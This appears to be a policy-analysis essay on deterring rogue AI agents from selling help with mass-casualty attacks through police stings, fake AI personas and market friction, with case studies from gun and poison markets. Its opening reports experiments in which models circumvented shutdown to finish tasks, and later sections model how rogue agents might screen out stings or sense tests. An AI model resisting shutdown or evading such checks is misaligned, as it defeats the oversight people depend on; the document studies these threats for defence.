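Shutdown is the threat that matters most for a rogue agent, but the evidence that models resist it is weaker than it looks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a study that told thirteen models, partway through a set of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained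 how to comply or gave the reason for the shutdown.

If a model lets itself be shut down as soon as somebody asks clearly, its earlier resistance was probably an attempt to finish the maths problems. Threatening such a model with shutdown might have little effect on what it does beforehand. Thorstad also argues that having goals isn't enough to make an agent preserve itself, because it may have other goals that conflict with staying on.

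Rogue agents may respond to the threat of shutdown more than ordinary models like those in these tests. An agent that has to pay for its own computing and does nothing to stay running will eventually stop, so the agents still operating after a year would tend to be those that act to preserve themselves or their lineage. Nobody has tested whether rogue agents do respond more, and none of the experiments offered an agent the chance to commit a serious crime while varying what the agent itself stood to lose.

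### Agents that expect shutdown anyway

A different objection accepts that AI agents weigh costs but concludes that penalties still won't deter them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider a game between humans and AI systems that are about as capable as people and have conflicting goals. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

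In that situation, an AI system already expects humans to shut it down or change its goals if they can. Threatening to punish it for a particular crime adds "no marginal disincentive", because the punishment can't make it worse off. Capital punishment has the same problem, because someone who already faces execution risks nothing more by committing another crime.

The argument is correct for an agent that is certain it will be destroyed. In the break-even model, D includes only the extra loss from accepting a sting. If the $5 million lineage with 2% linkage already expects to lose everything, D is zero, and stings can't deter it.

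Most rogue agents probably wouldn't be so certain. Suppose the lineage thinks it has a 50% chance of losing everything soon, whatever it does, and the profit on the job stays the same. D falls by half to $51,000 and the break-even share is 16%, so stings still have a good chance of deterring it. If it thinks the chance of losing everything is 90%, the break-even share rises to about 50%. Defenders with limited resources would pursue the most dangerous agents first, and this alone would give other agents a reason to refuse mass-casualty work.

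Defenders could widen the difference by promising milder treatment to agents that refuse. Salib and Goldstein's analysis of basic rights for AI systems, such as a right not to be deleted, shows how fragile such a promise can be. In one version of their model, humans don't destroy AI systems but make them work mostly for human ends. The systems get 1,500 points for obeying, compared with 1,000 for fighting back, and humans get 3,500. Neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, although the AI systems would get 3,000 points if humans left them alone.

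But this arrangement works only if the AI systems get more than 1,000 points and humans keep more than the 3,000 they would have by leaving the systems alone. If the prize for a successful attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, there aren't enough points to satisfy both conditions. An agent also has to believe the promise, and it would have good reason to doubt one from authorities that want every rogue agent shut down.

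Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that peace is worth more to them than conflict. With Arbel, they later proposed a new kind of company that humans would own and AI systems would run. A system with property in such a company would have something to lose. In May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create companies run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026).

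According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, critics worry that AI rights would blur who is accountable for harm and could help AI systems displace people from power. In any case, a rogue agent is by definition outside such an arrangement. The proposal could reduce the number of agents that go rogue, or give some a reason to return to an owner's control, but it would not raise the penalty for those that stayed rogue.

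### One copy as evidence about the rest

Copying also helps defenders in one way. If the copies in a lineage share one disposition, then any copy that accepts a fake client's offer provides evidence about all of them. A single sting might therefore justify action against every copy that defenders could find in a lineage of 200, whereas police have to build a separate case against each human seller.

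The strength of that evidence depends on how often an unwilling lineage would accept an offer through chance or misunderstanding. Suppose defenders initially put the probability that a lineage is willing at 1%, and that a willing lineage accepts an offer 90% of the time and an unwilling one 1% of the time. One acceptance raises the probability to 48%, which is a poor basis for destroying 200 copies. A second acceptance, from another copy, raises it to 99%.

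The second answer adds that much only if the copies' mistakes are independent. An ambiguous offer that misleads one copy will probably mislead an identical copy in the same way, so the second yes adds almost nothing. Defenders would learn more from a different approach, or from tests on a captured copy.

They would also have to know which systems belong to the lineage. An agent's goals depend on its instructions, memory and surroundings as well as its weights, so identical weights are not enough. Okamoto and colleagues cut Gemini's compliance from 100% to 34% by adding a few words about a fine, without changing its weights. In Ånestrand's scenario, copies of the leaked model work for criminals, governments and themselves. If one agent accepted the offer, that would be some evidence about all of them, but much stronger evidence about copies with the same instructions. If the model had been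 released openly, lawful businesses would also be running the same weights.

Action against a whole lineage can prevent attacks even if it deters none of the copies. Copies with indexical goals may care nothing about one another, yet all be willing to take the job. Shutting them all down removes the danger, but the threat of a shutdown wouldn't have stopped the first copy from accepting. If the copies do value the lineage, the threat gives each of them a reason to stop the others from taking such jobs.

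Courts that couldn't tell two people apart have occasionally held both liable. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian case in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was a child's father, and neither would admit to being the father. The court ordered both to pay child support. Destroying hundreds of AI agents based on one agent's answer would be a far larger step, and a mistake would affect every copy at once.

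The penalty also weakens if the remaining copies know that defenders have already condemned their lineage because one copy accepted an offer. Accepting other offers no longer puts the lineage at risk, so each copy has only its own $2,000 left to lose. Defenders would have to find as many copies as they could before revealing that they had caught the first.

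## What stings do to a genuine client's search

When sellers refuse offers that might be stings, they also turn away genuine clients, who then have to keep looking. Economists call the time, money and risk that a buyer puts into looking "search costs". These are high in a thin market because it has few buyers and sellers. A market for mass-casualty attacks would be extremely thin, because very few people want such attacks.

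Illegality makes the search even harder, because sellers have to let customers find them while hiding from the police. *#Sponseredathlete*, a study of how people market performance-enhancing drugs on social media, calls this the "transparency paradox", a term from earlier research.

Defenders can interfere with a genuine client's search by posing as buyers or as sellers. Fake buyers make sellers wary of strangers, so more sellers refuse the client, while fake sellers catch the client himself.

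### A model of the search

Suppose a client contacts sellers one at a time. Each contact has a chance w of being a willing and able seller, and a chance f of being a fake seller who leads the police to the client. Otherwise the contact refuses, doesn't answer or can't do the job, and the client tries someone else. Each contact therefore ends the search with chance w + f, and the search takes 1 / (w + f) contacts on average. The chance that it ends in success is:

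w / (w + f)

| Willing sellers (w) | Fake sellers (f) | Client eventually succeeds | Average number of contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 200 |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 1% | 2% | 33% | 33 |
| 0.5% | 2% | 20% | 40 |

If there are no fake sellers, a client who never gives up always succeeds, and fake buyers who frighten off half the willing sellers only double the length of his search. Once there are fake sellers, each extra contact may be the police, so the same fake buyers also cut his chance of success from 33% to 20%.

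Most people eventually give up. With no fake sellers, a client who stops after 50 contacts has a 39% chance of success when w is 1% and a 22% chance when w is 0.5%. So fake buyers alone can prevent some attacks, but only those by impatient clients.

The client's chance of success depends only on the ratio of fake sellers (f) to willing ones (w), so defenders need fewer fakes in a thin market. To bring the chance down to 50%, they would need 1,000 equally easy-to-find fakes in a market with 1,000 willing sellers, but only five in a market with five. Anyone who refuses the client and reports him to the police also counts towards f, if the report leads to him. A fake seller who never identifies the client doesn't count.

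The two kinds of sting can also reinforce each other. Suppose sellers receive 100 genuine offers and 20 fake ones, so that 17% of offers are stings. If fake sellers and long searches remove half the genuine offers, the same 20 fake ones make up 29% of the total. Any seller whose break-even share lies between 17% and 29% would now refuse, provided it noticed the change. That would lower w again and make the next client's search longer.

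### The illegal gun trade in Chicago

In *Underground Gun Markets*, Cook, Ludwig and colleagues (2007) found that buying a gun in Chicago was much harder than one gang member suggested when he compared it to using a drive-through window. They studied a poor area on the South Side with about 48,000 residents, in a city that had banned most handguns since 1982. One of them, the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh, interviewed more than 500 people there, including gang leaders, thieves, 12 major suppliers and 11 brokers who arranged sales. He interviewed the people he could reach, so they are not a random sample.

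Brokers sold most of their guns for $150 to $350. These were generally cheap pistols of a kind that websites listed for $50 to $100. Brokers typically charged $30 to $50 per deal for knowing who was selling. The mark-up on ammunition was far larger. One young man paid $50 for ten bullets, when the same money would have bought 500 legally.

Even the brokers said 30–40% of their attempted deals failed. Sometimes the supplier had no gun, or the broker and the customer couldn't agree on a place to meet. In other cases the broker distrusted the customer or took him for an undercover officer. Of 17 regular thieves, only one said he could find a gun in less than a week.

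Cook and colleagues blame these costs on the market being both illegal and thin. A thin market can organise itself if it is legal, as collectors of antique dolls have done on eBay, and drug dealers with a steady flow of customers have a reason to build a reputation even though their trade is illegal. The South Side gun trade had neither advantage. The researchers estimate that it made at most 1,400 sales a year, compared with at least 200,000 sales of cocaine.

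In a theory that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1982, each additional trader makes it easier for the others to find a partner, and easier trade attracts more traders. The process should also run in reverse, so driving out some sellers could make the market less attractive to those who remain.

Police pressure helped keep the market thin. Gangs were well placed to sell guns but mostly avoided it, because guns drew police attention to their much more profitable drug business. The study doesn't separate undercover purchases from other policing, such as the confiscation of more than 10,000 guns a year. Low gun ownership in the city probably mattered too, though the handgun ban didn't appear to have reduced it.

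How hard it is to get a gun also seems to affect crime. Robbers with guns take more than twice as much as other robbers, yet only about 27% of personal robberies in the United States involved a gun. Many robbers presumably couldn't get one easily, although longer sentences for gun crime may also have deterred some.

Much of the friction on the South Side was local. Many residents didn't use the gun shops in the suburbs because they rarely left a few blocks, partly for fear of crossing another gang's territory. A client looking for an AI seller would face no such boundary, and the seller could deliver advice anywhere, but he would be seeking something much rarer than a pistol. Cook and colleagues mention a report that Iraqi agents in the 1990s offered the director of a Russian nuclear research centre $2 billion for a warhead. By the researchers' rough estimate, producing one cost the United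 States no more than $80 million. The agents evidently expected to pay a very large premium, although a single reported offer isn't a market price.

### Sellers who avoid strangers

In 2016, interviewers asked 221 men in Illinois prisons how they had obtained and sold guns. *Results of the Chicago Inmate Survey of Gun Access and Use* (Cook, Pollack and White, 2018) reports that only 28 had sold or traded a gun in the six months before their arrest. About 93% of them had dealt with someone they knew. Eleven of the 28 said they worried about selling to undercover officers, and one man said he had accidentally traded a gun to an officer. The other 17 were not concerned, which makes sense if they dealt only with friends.

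Almost 40% of the men who had sold or traded guns said they would have sold to anyone who wanted one. If all of them would have sold to a friend, a stranger's w was about 40% of a friend's. This is a rough figure from a very small group, and sellers may avoid strangers for fear of robbery as well as the police.

Such answers may also overstate how open sellers are. Ways & Means' *How Do Criminals Get Their Guns* (2018), a Duke University podcast, describes earlier interviews in a Chicago jail. One inmate said he would sell a gun to pretty much anybody, but when the interviewer, a white man in his fifties, asked whether that included him, the inmate laughed and said, "Not you, man!"

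Buyers in the prison survey were much less worried. Only 3% of gun owners mentioned undercover police when asked what they would want to know about a gun or its supplier. The question was open-ended, so others may have shared the worry without mentioning it. But Chicago police were known for undercover gun purchases, which threaten sellers, not buyers, so the city's experience is evidence about fake buyers and has very little bearing on fake sellers.

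Many of these men took a long time to find a gun, but they did find one. Of 65 who had been looking for a gun and remembered how long it took, about 40% needed more than a week and 15% more than a month. The survey covered men whose records involved guns, so it would have missed many who looked for one and gave up.

### Clients who found the police

In early December 2014, Cheng Le, of Manhattan, contacted a dark-web vendor known for selling lethal poisons and asked for ricin. An FBI employee had taken over the vendor's identity. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Sentenced to 16 Years in Prison*, Le intended to resell the poison and claimed to have buyers already. The FBI sent him a harmless imitation and arrested him on 23 December, after he collected it. The vendor's reputation helped customers choose him, which made it useful to the FBI, as it would have been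 to a real poison seller.

Jason Siesser, whom an undercover FBI operation caught in 2018, kept trying to buy a highly toxic chemical after losing his money on a first order. According to the US Department of Justice, he sent bitcoin on 4 July, but the seller didn't ship the chemical. Siesser kept writing to the seller, ordered again on 5 August for the equivalent of $150, and on 23 August signed for a package that contained an inert substance. The department's announcement doesn't make clear who was running the seller's account, so the first order may have gone to the police, a fraudster or a real vendor.

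Officers searching Siesser's home also found other toxic chemicals, which he had ordered that March. This illustrates an advantage of fake sellers over fake buyers, which is that a fake seller can stop a client from buying from anyone. A fake buyer may cause one seller to refuse the next client, but that client can then go elsewhere.

Neither man clearly fits the definition of a genuine client. Le had a particular victim in mind, and Siesser wrote that he wished one person would die, although he had ordered enough to kill about 300 people. Their cases still show that people looking for very dangerous goods sometimes reach the police first. Others reached a real seller, Jesse Korff, who was shipping toxins to customers in four countries about a year before Le's arrest. So both w and f were above zero in this trade, but nobody can calculate their ratio, because clients who succeed quietly or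 give up leave no court record.

Police have also used fake sellers against ordinary drug users. *New psychoactive substances in Eurasia*, a study of six countries, reports that police in Belarus sometimes created false darknet pages and arrested people who tried to buy from them.

### Fraudulent sellers

Many apparent sellers would be fraudsters who take a deposit and deliver nothing. Let r be the chance that a contact is one of them. The client then loses r / (w + f) deposits on average before his search ends. With w at 1%, r at 10% and no police posing as sellers (f = 0), that is ten deposits. If each deposit is $1,000 and he waits two weeks each time, he loses $10,000 and about five months.

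Fraud can stop him altogether if his money runs out. With the same numbers, a client who can afford only five deposits has a 38% chance of finding a real seller, even with no police in the market. Adding fake sellers at 2% lowers this to 24%, assuming they also ask for deposits.

In March 2026, authorities in 23 countries took down more than 373,000 dark-web sites in Operation Alice, a German-led police operation. They attribute the sites to one man in China. More than 90,000 of the sites advertised images of child sexual abuse, and others offered criminal services such as stolen card data, but he never delivered the advertised material, according to eucrim's *Operation Alice Exposes Fraudulent CSAM Platform*. Europol estimated that about 10,000 people had paid him around 345,000 euros in total, CTV News reports. That is about 35 euros per customer and less than one euro per site, so putting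 up a false offer must have cost him almost nothing.

The fraud also produced evidence against his customers. Analysts linked thousands of small sites to one another through cryptocurrency payments, according to ITPro's *Dark web platforms taken down in international operation*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Alice Takes Down 370,000+ Dark Web Sites* calls the network a "useful honeypot", through which police identified 440 customers over nearly five years. More than 100 of them are still under investigation.

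The 440 were only 4.4% of those who paid. If fake sellers identified clients at that rate, an f of 2% would shrink to 0.09%, and a client facing a w of 1% would succeed 92% of the time. Defenders who ran the sites themselves from the start would probably do better. Le and Siesser, for example, both had to give a delivery address. But a client who wants only advice doesn't need to give one, so his payment might be the main way to trace him.

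### How fraud can destroy a market

Fraud can drive good sellers out of a market as well as waste a client's money. In Akerlof's analysis of used cars, wary buyers pay less, and sellers of good cars are the first to leave at the lower price.

Suppose ten genuine sellers would do a job for minimum fees of $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000, and five fraudsters will take any fee. A client would pay $10,000 for guaranteed delivery. Since ten of the fifteen sellers are genuine, he offers two-thirds of that, or $6,667. The four genuine sellers who need more drop out, which makes fraud more likely and lowers his offer again. The market settles at $5,000, with five genuine sellers and five fraudsters.

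Now suppose fake buyers add $1,000 worth of risk to every genuine seller's minimum. Fraudsters don't raise theirs, because they never meant to do the job. The client's offer falls to $5,000 as before, but one more genuine seller drops out at that price. The offer then falls to $4,444, $3,750, $2,857 and $1,667, by which point no genuine seller is left. In this example the market starts close to collapse, so a small added risk is enough to cause it, and a real market might be far from that point. A rich client who would pay $100,000 for certain delivery could also prevent the collapse, because his first offer would be above every seller's minimum.

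Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft applied Akerlof's argument to online crime in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009). Criminals in open chat rooms were offering stolen card numbers for a tiny fraction of what the cards could yield. Herley and Florêncio argued that cheats in effect tax every honest deal there. Criminals who can avoid the tax by working in established groups will do so, which leaves beginners and the people who cheat them in the open market.

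Customer reviews help buyers in busy illegal markets judge which sellers are genuine. A young drug user interviewed for *Am I gonna get in trouble*, a study of substance use among sexual minority men, compared buying on the darknet to using Amazon because customers rated each vendor out of five stars. A market for mass-casualty attacks could hardly produce such ratings, because very few jobs would be completed and a client who had just carried out an attack would be unlikely to return to review the seller. Any vendor who did gain a good reputation would also become worth impersonating, as happened to the one Le approached.

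### Moving to trusted circles

If strangers might be police or fraudsters, clients and sellers can choose to deal only with people they know, as they usually do in illegal markets. *Social Capital and Social Networks of Hidden Drug Abuse in Hong Kong* reports that some users and dealers traded only with acquaintances, partly to avoid undercover police, and that some newcomers needed an introduction. Cook, Pollack and White (2019) report in *Key Findings* that 30% of guns in the Chicago prison survey came from friends and 13% from acquaintances.

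Some people on the South Side joined or stayed in a gang to keep their access to guns. But gang membership may help less than they expected. In the prison survey, men who said they were in a gang took as long on average to find a gun as the other men.

Moving to a trusted circle protects a client from fake sellers but leaves him with fewer people to ask. Suppose he has five trusted contacts and no risk of meeting the police. If each contact has a 1% chance of being willing and able to help, he has a 5% chance of finding help, compared with 33% in the open market with fake sellers at 2%. Forcing him out of the open market would then help defenders a lot. But if he belongs to a violent group and each contact has a 10% chance of being willing and able, his chance of finding help rises to 41%, higher than in the open market. Stings therefore hinder isolated clients most and organised ones least,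 and organised clients may also be better at carrying out an attack.

Police can make trusted circles riskier by turning their members into informants. An article from the Russell Sage Foundation suggests offering lighter sentences to people caught with guns if they reveal where they got the guns. Friends and relatives who supply guns might then hesitate to do so. Undercover purchases by strangers would have much less effect on them.

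It is hard to say what a trusted circle would be for an AI seller. Almost all the gang members in the prison survey had grown up or gone to school with the rest of their gang. A rogue AI agent has no such history with anyone. It would have to rely on past dealings or on someone else's recommendation, and defenders can build up a record of dealings or take over the source of a recommendation. It could trust other copies from its lineage more easily, but they would not usually be the clients.

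### Cheap searches and patient clients

AI could also help a client who would otherwise give up after 50 messages by sending thousands, which would undo much of the delay that fake buyers cause. The extra messages would not change the ratio of w to f. A client who can contact ten times as many sellers a day reaches a real or fake one ten times sooner, but the odds that it is real stay the same.

With w at 1% and f at 2%, a client who writes to 100 sellers at once has a 63% chance of reaching at least one willing seller and an 87% chance of reaching at least one fake one. If every fake seller led to an immediate arrest, he would find help and avoid the police only 8.5% of the time, far less often than if he asked them one at a time and stopped at the first success. But if the police took months to identify him, he might get what he wanted before they arrived. The FBI took about three weeks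 to arrest Le, while the Alice investigation ran for nearly five years.

Patience protects a client only when there are no fake sellers. If f is twice w, the police catch two-thirds of clients however long they are prepared to search. A client who expects to die in the attack may not fear prison, but an arrest still stops him. If the attack depends on several separate suppliers, he risks arrest each time he looks for one. With a 33% chance of finding each supplier before the police find him, he has an 11% chance of finding two and a 4% chance of finding three. He runs this risk only once if a single AI seller can do everything he needs.

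Defenders also have to consider all clients together. If ten clients search independently and each has a 20% chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. To keep that figure below 10%, defenders would have to cut each client's chance to about 1%, which takes 99 fake sellers for every willing one. That is conceivable with three willing sellers, but would be very difficult with three thousand.

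## Computer-generated buyers and how sellers would screen them

Fake buyers, like fake sellers, are most effective in a thin market. Suppose genuine clients make 10 mass-casualty offers a year. If defenders add 50 fake ones, the sting share is 50/60, or 83%. If they add 990, it is 99%. With G genuine offers, the number of fakes needed to reach a sting share of q is:

Gq / (1 − q)

| Sting share | Fakes needed with 10 genuine offers | Fakes needed with 1,000 genuine offers |
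|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 83% | 50 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 90 | 9,000 |
| 95% | 190 | 19,000 |
| 99% | 990 | 99,000 |

The share of fake offers needed to deter sellers depends on how much they can lose. With 10 genuine offers, a single fake would deter a lineage whose break-even share is 9%. A copy with only $2,000 to lose has a break-even share of 83%, so deterring it would take 50 fakes. Deterring an expendable copy with $100 to lose would take about 1,000.

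These numbers stay small only while each client writes to few sellers. If ten clients each used software to contact 1,000 sellers, they would make 10,000 offers, and 990 fakes would be only 9% of the total. Defenders also don't know how many genuine offers there are. If they plan for 10 and there are 100, their 990 fakes still produce a sting share of 91%, but if there are 1,000, the share is about 50%.

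An undercover officer can keep up only a few convincing conversations at once, so hundreds of fake offers would probably require personas, invented online identities that software generates and operates. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on AI in cybersecurity, points out that once someone has built and checked an AI agent, running many copies costs very little more. It lists honeypots that adapt to an intruder among the possible uses.

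### What AI personas have achieved

American police created fake online personas before they had AI. The Memphis Police Department used a Facebook account under the name of a fictional protester, Bob Smith, to connect with local activists, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025). AI has made such deceptions more convincing, cheaper and easier to run in large numbers.

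One product of this kind is Overwatch, which the New York company Massive Blue sells to police departments. The company advertises "lifelike virtual agents" that infiltrate criminal networks, and departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it, according to 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* reports that the software scans open social media for possible suspects, then adopts a persona. Its personas include Jason, a shy, bilingual 14-year-old of Ecuadorian descent, and a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, who speaks her Yemeni parents' dialect of Arabic.

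As of summer 2024, Overwatch had not led to any known arrests. The sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, reported none after his office had used it for six months and spent nearly half a million dollars, although the office was following a lead in an arson case. Massive Blue declined to say which departments were its customers or how many arrests it had helped them make.

A lack of arrests doesn't prove that the personas were unconvincing, since they may have contacted very few people, or people who had committed no crime. A defender planning a sting on AI sellers would want to know how many targets replied, how many kept talking, and how many realised they were talking to software.

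Outsiders have found it hard to check such things. When a Pinal County supervisor asked about the programme, the chief deputy told him the details were "essentially trade secrets". Koebler, a journalist at 404 Media, filed a public records request, *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, for contracts, training material and reports of any case in which police had used the product. The county released emails, but the company's presentations and some attachments were missing, so Koebler appealed. The county asked him to identify the missing files and eventually closed the request, saying it had been unable to contact him. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (August 2026) still described a company that offered AI personas to police departments across the country.

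A national government could easily afford this. If each approach cost $500, 990 approaches would cost $495,000, about what Pinal County spent.

Some stings that sound automated are mostly run by people. Cole (2026), in *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child*, reported the arrest of a school maintenance worker who allegedly tried to meet an AI persona he took for a 15-year-old boy. But AI supplied only the photograph, and an officer in Livonia, Michigan, set up the dating profile and posed as the boy in the conversation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026), which summarises Cole's account of the police affidavit. Police in Connecticut similarly use AI to make undercover officers look younger (*Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026)). These cases are evidence that AI can make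 a useful picture for a sting, but a seller who deals only in text may never ask for one.

Researchers at the Criminal Investigation Police University of China have automated an earlier stage of the work, according to Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web*. They built a system that logs in to dark-web sites, compiles lists and downloads images, and they trained a model to translate and assess the Chinese text. Such tools might help defenders decide which sellers to approach, but reading an advertisement is much easier than convincing the person or system behind it that a client is real.

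Chatbots that pose as victims to waste fraudsters' time are closer to fake buyers, because they have to keep a criminal talking. Their job is easier, though, because a bot that fools a fraudster for only an hour has still wasted an hour of his time. A fake buyer fails if the seller sees through it, even after an hour, and the seller may then be better at spotting the next one.

The largest numbers come from a commercial deception. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used its Claude models to run more than 4,700 personas on a network of dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, they exchanged about 2.36 million messages, or about 500 per persona, with at least 25,000 people, according to Gulf News' *4,700 fake AI dating profiles talked to 25,000 people*. Anthropic says users couldn't tell the personas from humans, but the studio's system tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

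The scale would be more than enough for stings, since 4,700 fake offers alongside 10 genuine ones would make 99.8% of offers stings. But dating app users hope the other person is real, and believing it costs them a few coins. A seller considering a mass-casualty job has far more reason to be suspicious.

### Why a thousand personas may count as fewer

Personas from one generator tend to resemble one another, so a seller that recognises one may be able to reject the rest. In a February 2026 report on the misuse of its models, OpenAI matched posts by six X accounts to one batch of comments from a single ChatGPT account, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). OpenAI had the generator's own records, whereas a seller would see only the offers that reached it. Copies of a seller could compare the offers they received, but that contact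 would give defenders another way to find the whole lineage.

If all 990 fakes come from one generator and a seller learns to recognise every one, the sting share among the remaining offers falls from 99% to zero. If the fakes come from ten unrelated generators instead, 99 from each, a seller that recognises the work of nine still faces 99 fakes and 10 genuine offers, a sting share of 91%. Defenders would therefore gain more from adding a second generator than from doubling the output of the first. But unrelated generators may be hard to find, because models from different companies make many of the same errors and may well write similar fake clients.

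Software can invent a thousand people in an afternoon, but an account with a two-year history takes two years to build. Fake accounts don't automatically gain followers either. In one of the influence operations that OpenAI described, most of the Facebook pages had only a few hundred. The dating apps hired gig workers who could join live video calls and follow users on social media, which the apps' personas could not do convincingly. About a quarter of the profiles a user saw belonged to these workers.

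Defenders could prepare accounts years ahead, but each one might be usable only once. If a seller learns that a buyer was fake, or if the police have to reveal it in court, defenders can no longer use the history they built for that account.

A seller might respond by dealing only with clients who have a track record. This would exclude most of the fakes, but also most genuine clients, because someone planning a single massacre has no earlier ones to cite. If 20 of the 990 fakes and one in ten genuine clients have a suitable record, the seller is left with 20 fake offers and one genuine one, so about 95% of the offers are still stings.

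AI can also weaken the evidence that honest traders rely on. On the darknet, buyers caught a drug vendor called Klaasflakko posting AI-generated product photos that did not match what arrived. According to TRM Labs, buyers now warn one another that a photo no longer proves that a vendor has the goods. If personas made other kinds of proof as easy to forge, a genuine client would find it harder to prove he was genuine, even to a seller who had never met a fake buyer.

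### When defenders investigate one another

Large numbers of fake buyers would hinder police who pose as sellers to find genuine clients. If 990 fake buyers and 10 genuine clients contact sellers at random, 99% of the offers that reach a fake seller come from other defenders. An officer who spent a week on each offer would need almost two years, on average, to reach a genuine client.

The defenders' shared register of operations would help here too, but only if it were nearly complete. If it omits 5% of the fakes, about 50 unregistered ones remain alongside the 10 genuine offers, so 83% of the offers that appear real are still fake. Genuine offers would outnumber the remaining fakes only if the register included more than 980 of the 990 fakes. Police forces in friendly countries might achieve that, but intelligence services, private companies and governments that distrust one another probably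 would not.

False alarms would come not only from fake sellers but also from hosting companies, AI developers and members of the public, who would rightly report any of these offers they came across. Police can't ignore a report of a planned massacre, so each persona seen outside the intended market could set off an expensive investigation.

Defenders would save more effort by checking the register before making contact than afterwards, because a fake buyer could then avoid the fake sellers listed in it. But anyone who gained access to the register could tell which sellers were genuine by seeing which ones were not listed.

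These problems limit how many fake buyers are worth having. In the example, the first 50 raise the sting share from zero to 83%. The next 940 raise it by only 16 percentage points and add most of the false leads. The extra 940 are useful mainly if sellers can screen out most of the fakes.

### Screening as a question of error rates

A seller that screens its clients will let some fakes through and turn some genuine clients away. Suppose it rejects 95% of the fakes and only 5% of the genuine clients. On average, about 50 of the 990 fakes pass, along with 9.5 of the 10 genuine offers, so 84% of the offers that pass are still fake.

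Most offers that pass the screen are still fake, even though the screen is quite accurate. A genuine client is 19 times as likely to pass as a fake one (95% compared with 5%), but fake offers outnumbered genuine ones 99 to 1 before screening. Dividing those odds by 19 leaves about 5 fake offers for every genuine one. Similarly, even a good test for a rare disease can produce more false positives than true ones.

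| Fakes rejected | Genuine clients rejected | Fakes that pass | Genuine offers that pass | Sting share after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 990 | 10 | 99% |
| 80% | 5% | 198 | 9.5 | 95% |
| 95% | 5% | 49.5 | 9.5 | 84% |
| 95% | 50% | 49.5 | 5 | 91% |
| 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 9.5 | 51% |
| 99% | 50% | 9.9 | 5 | 66% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 1 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 1 | 5 | 17% |

A seller with a break-even share of 10% would have to reject about 99.9% of the fakes while keeping nearly all the genuine clients. The copy with $2,000 to lose would almost break even with the 95% screen, because its break-even share is 83%. Screening is therefore most useful to the sellers that were already hardest to deter.

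Screening increases the number of fakes defenders need. Against sellers that don't screen, 50 fakes produce a sting share of 83%. Against the 95% screen, the same 50 produce 21%, and defenders would need 950 to get back to 83%. They could afford that many if personas are as cheap to copy as the dating apps suggest, but not if each fake needed an officer and an account with years of history.

A seller could apply a second test. If it were as good as the first and independent of it, about 2.5 fakes and 9 genuine offers would pass both, for a sting share of 22%. But fakes that pass one test, like fraudsters, may be more likely to pass another. Suppose that 40 of the 990 fakes are excellent and pass every test, while the other 950 pass each test only 1% of the time. About 50 fakes pass the first test, as before, but about 40 of them also pass the second, so the sting share is still 82%.

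In the same example, adding more crude fakes helps little. If defenders increased them from 950 to 9,500, only about one would pass both tests, whereas doubling the excellent fakes to 80 would raise the sting share to 90%. Several dozen convincing fake buyers, perhaps with officers writing the important messages, could be more useful than thousands of crude ones.

### Why a seller would struggle to learn

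All these figures depend on the seller knowing how accurate its screen is. In practice it would have very little evidence of this, since it would rarely find out whether an offer it rejected was genuine. Even an accepted offer that leads to no loss may have come from defenders waiting to catch other copies of the seller.

By the rule of three, a seller would have to reject about 3,000 known fakes in a row to be 95% sure that its screen lets through no more than 0.1% of fakes. It couldn't learn by being caught, since a copy that defenders shut down can't use what it learned. Learning about genuine clients would be even harder because, with 10 genuine offers a year spread over hundreds of sellers, most sellers would never see one.

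Copies in a lineage could pool what they learned, and a seller could practise screening on fake clients it invented, though this would help only if it guessed well what police write. Defenders have a similar problem because they have seen very few genuine clients to imitate. But they can study the messages of people such as Le and Siesser after an arrest.

Language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. This might help an AI seller reject fake buyers, but it could also make the seller dismiss a genuine client as a test.

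Screening also makes it harder for genuine clients to find a seller. A client can try to prove himself by revealing more, but the seller might be a police officer. A demand for proof could therefore drive away the most careful clients and leave the desperate ones, along with any fake buyers whose operators had prepared for it. Those operators, unlike genuine clients, would have to stay within the legal limits on undercover conduct.

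### Which sellers would be left

Stings catch careless sellers first, so the sellers that remain will differ from those that were there at the start. Suppose 100 sellers are willing to take a mass-casualty job. Half are careless and accept 80% of the offers they receive, and half are careful and accept 10%. Defenders approach every seller once a year and shut down all those that accept. The average results would be:

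| Year | Careless sellers | Careful sellers | Share that accept | Sellers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 45% | 45 |
| 2 | 10 | 45 | 23% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 40.5 | 13% | 5.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 36.5 | 11% | 4 |

By the fourth year the number of sellers caught has fallen by 91%, although no seller in this example has changed its behaviour and 37 of the original 100 are still in business. Defenders might wrongly conclude from the fall that they had deterred nearly everyone.

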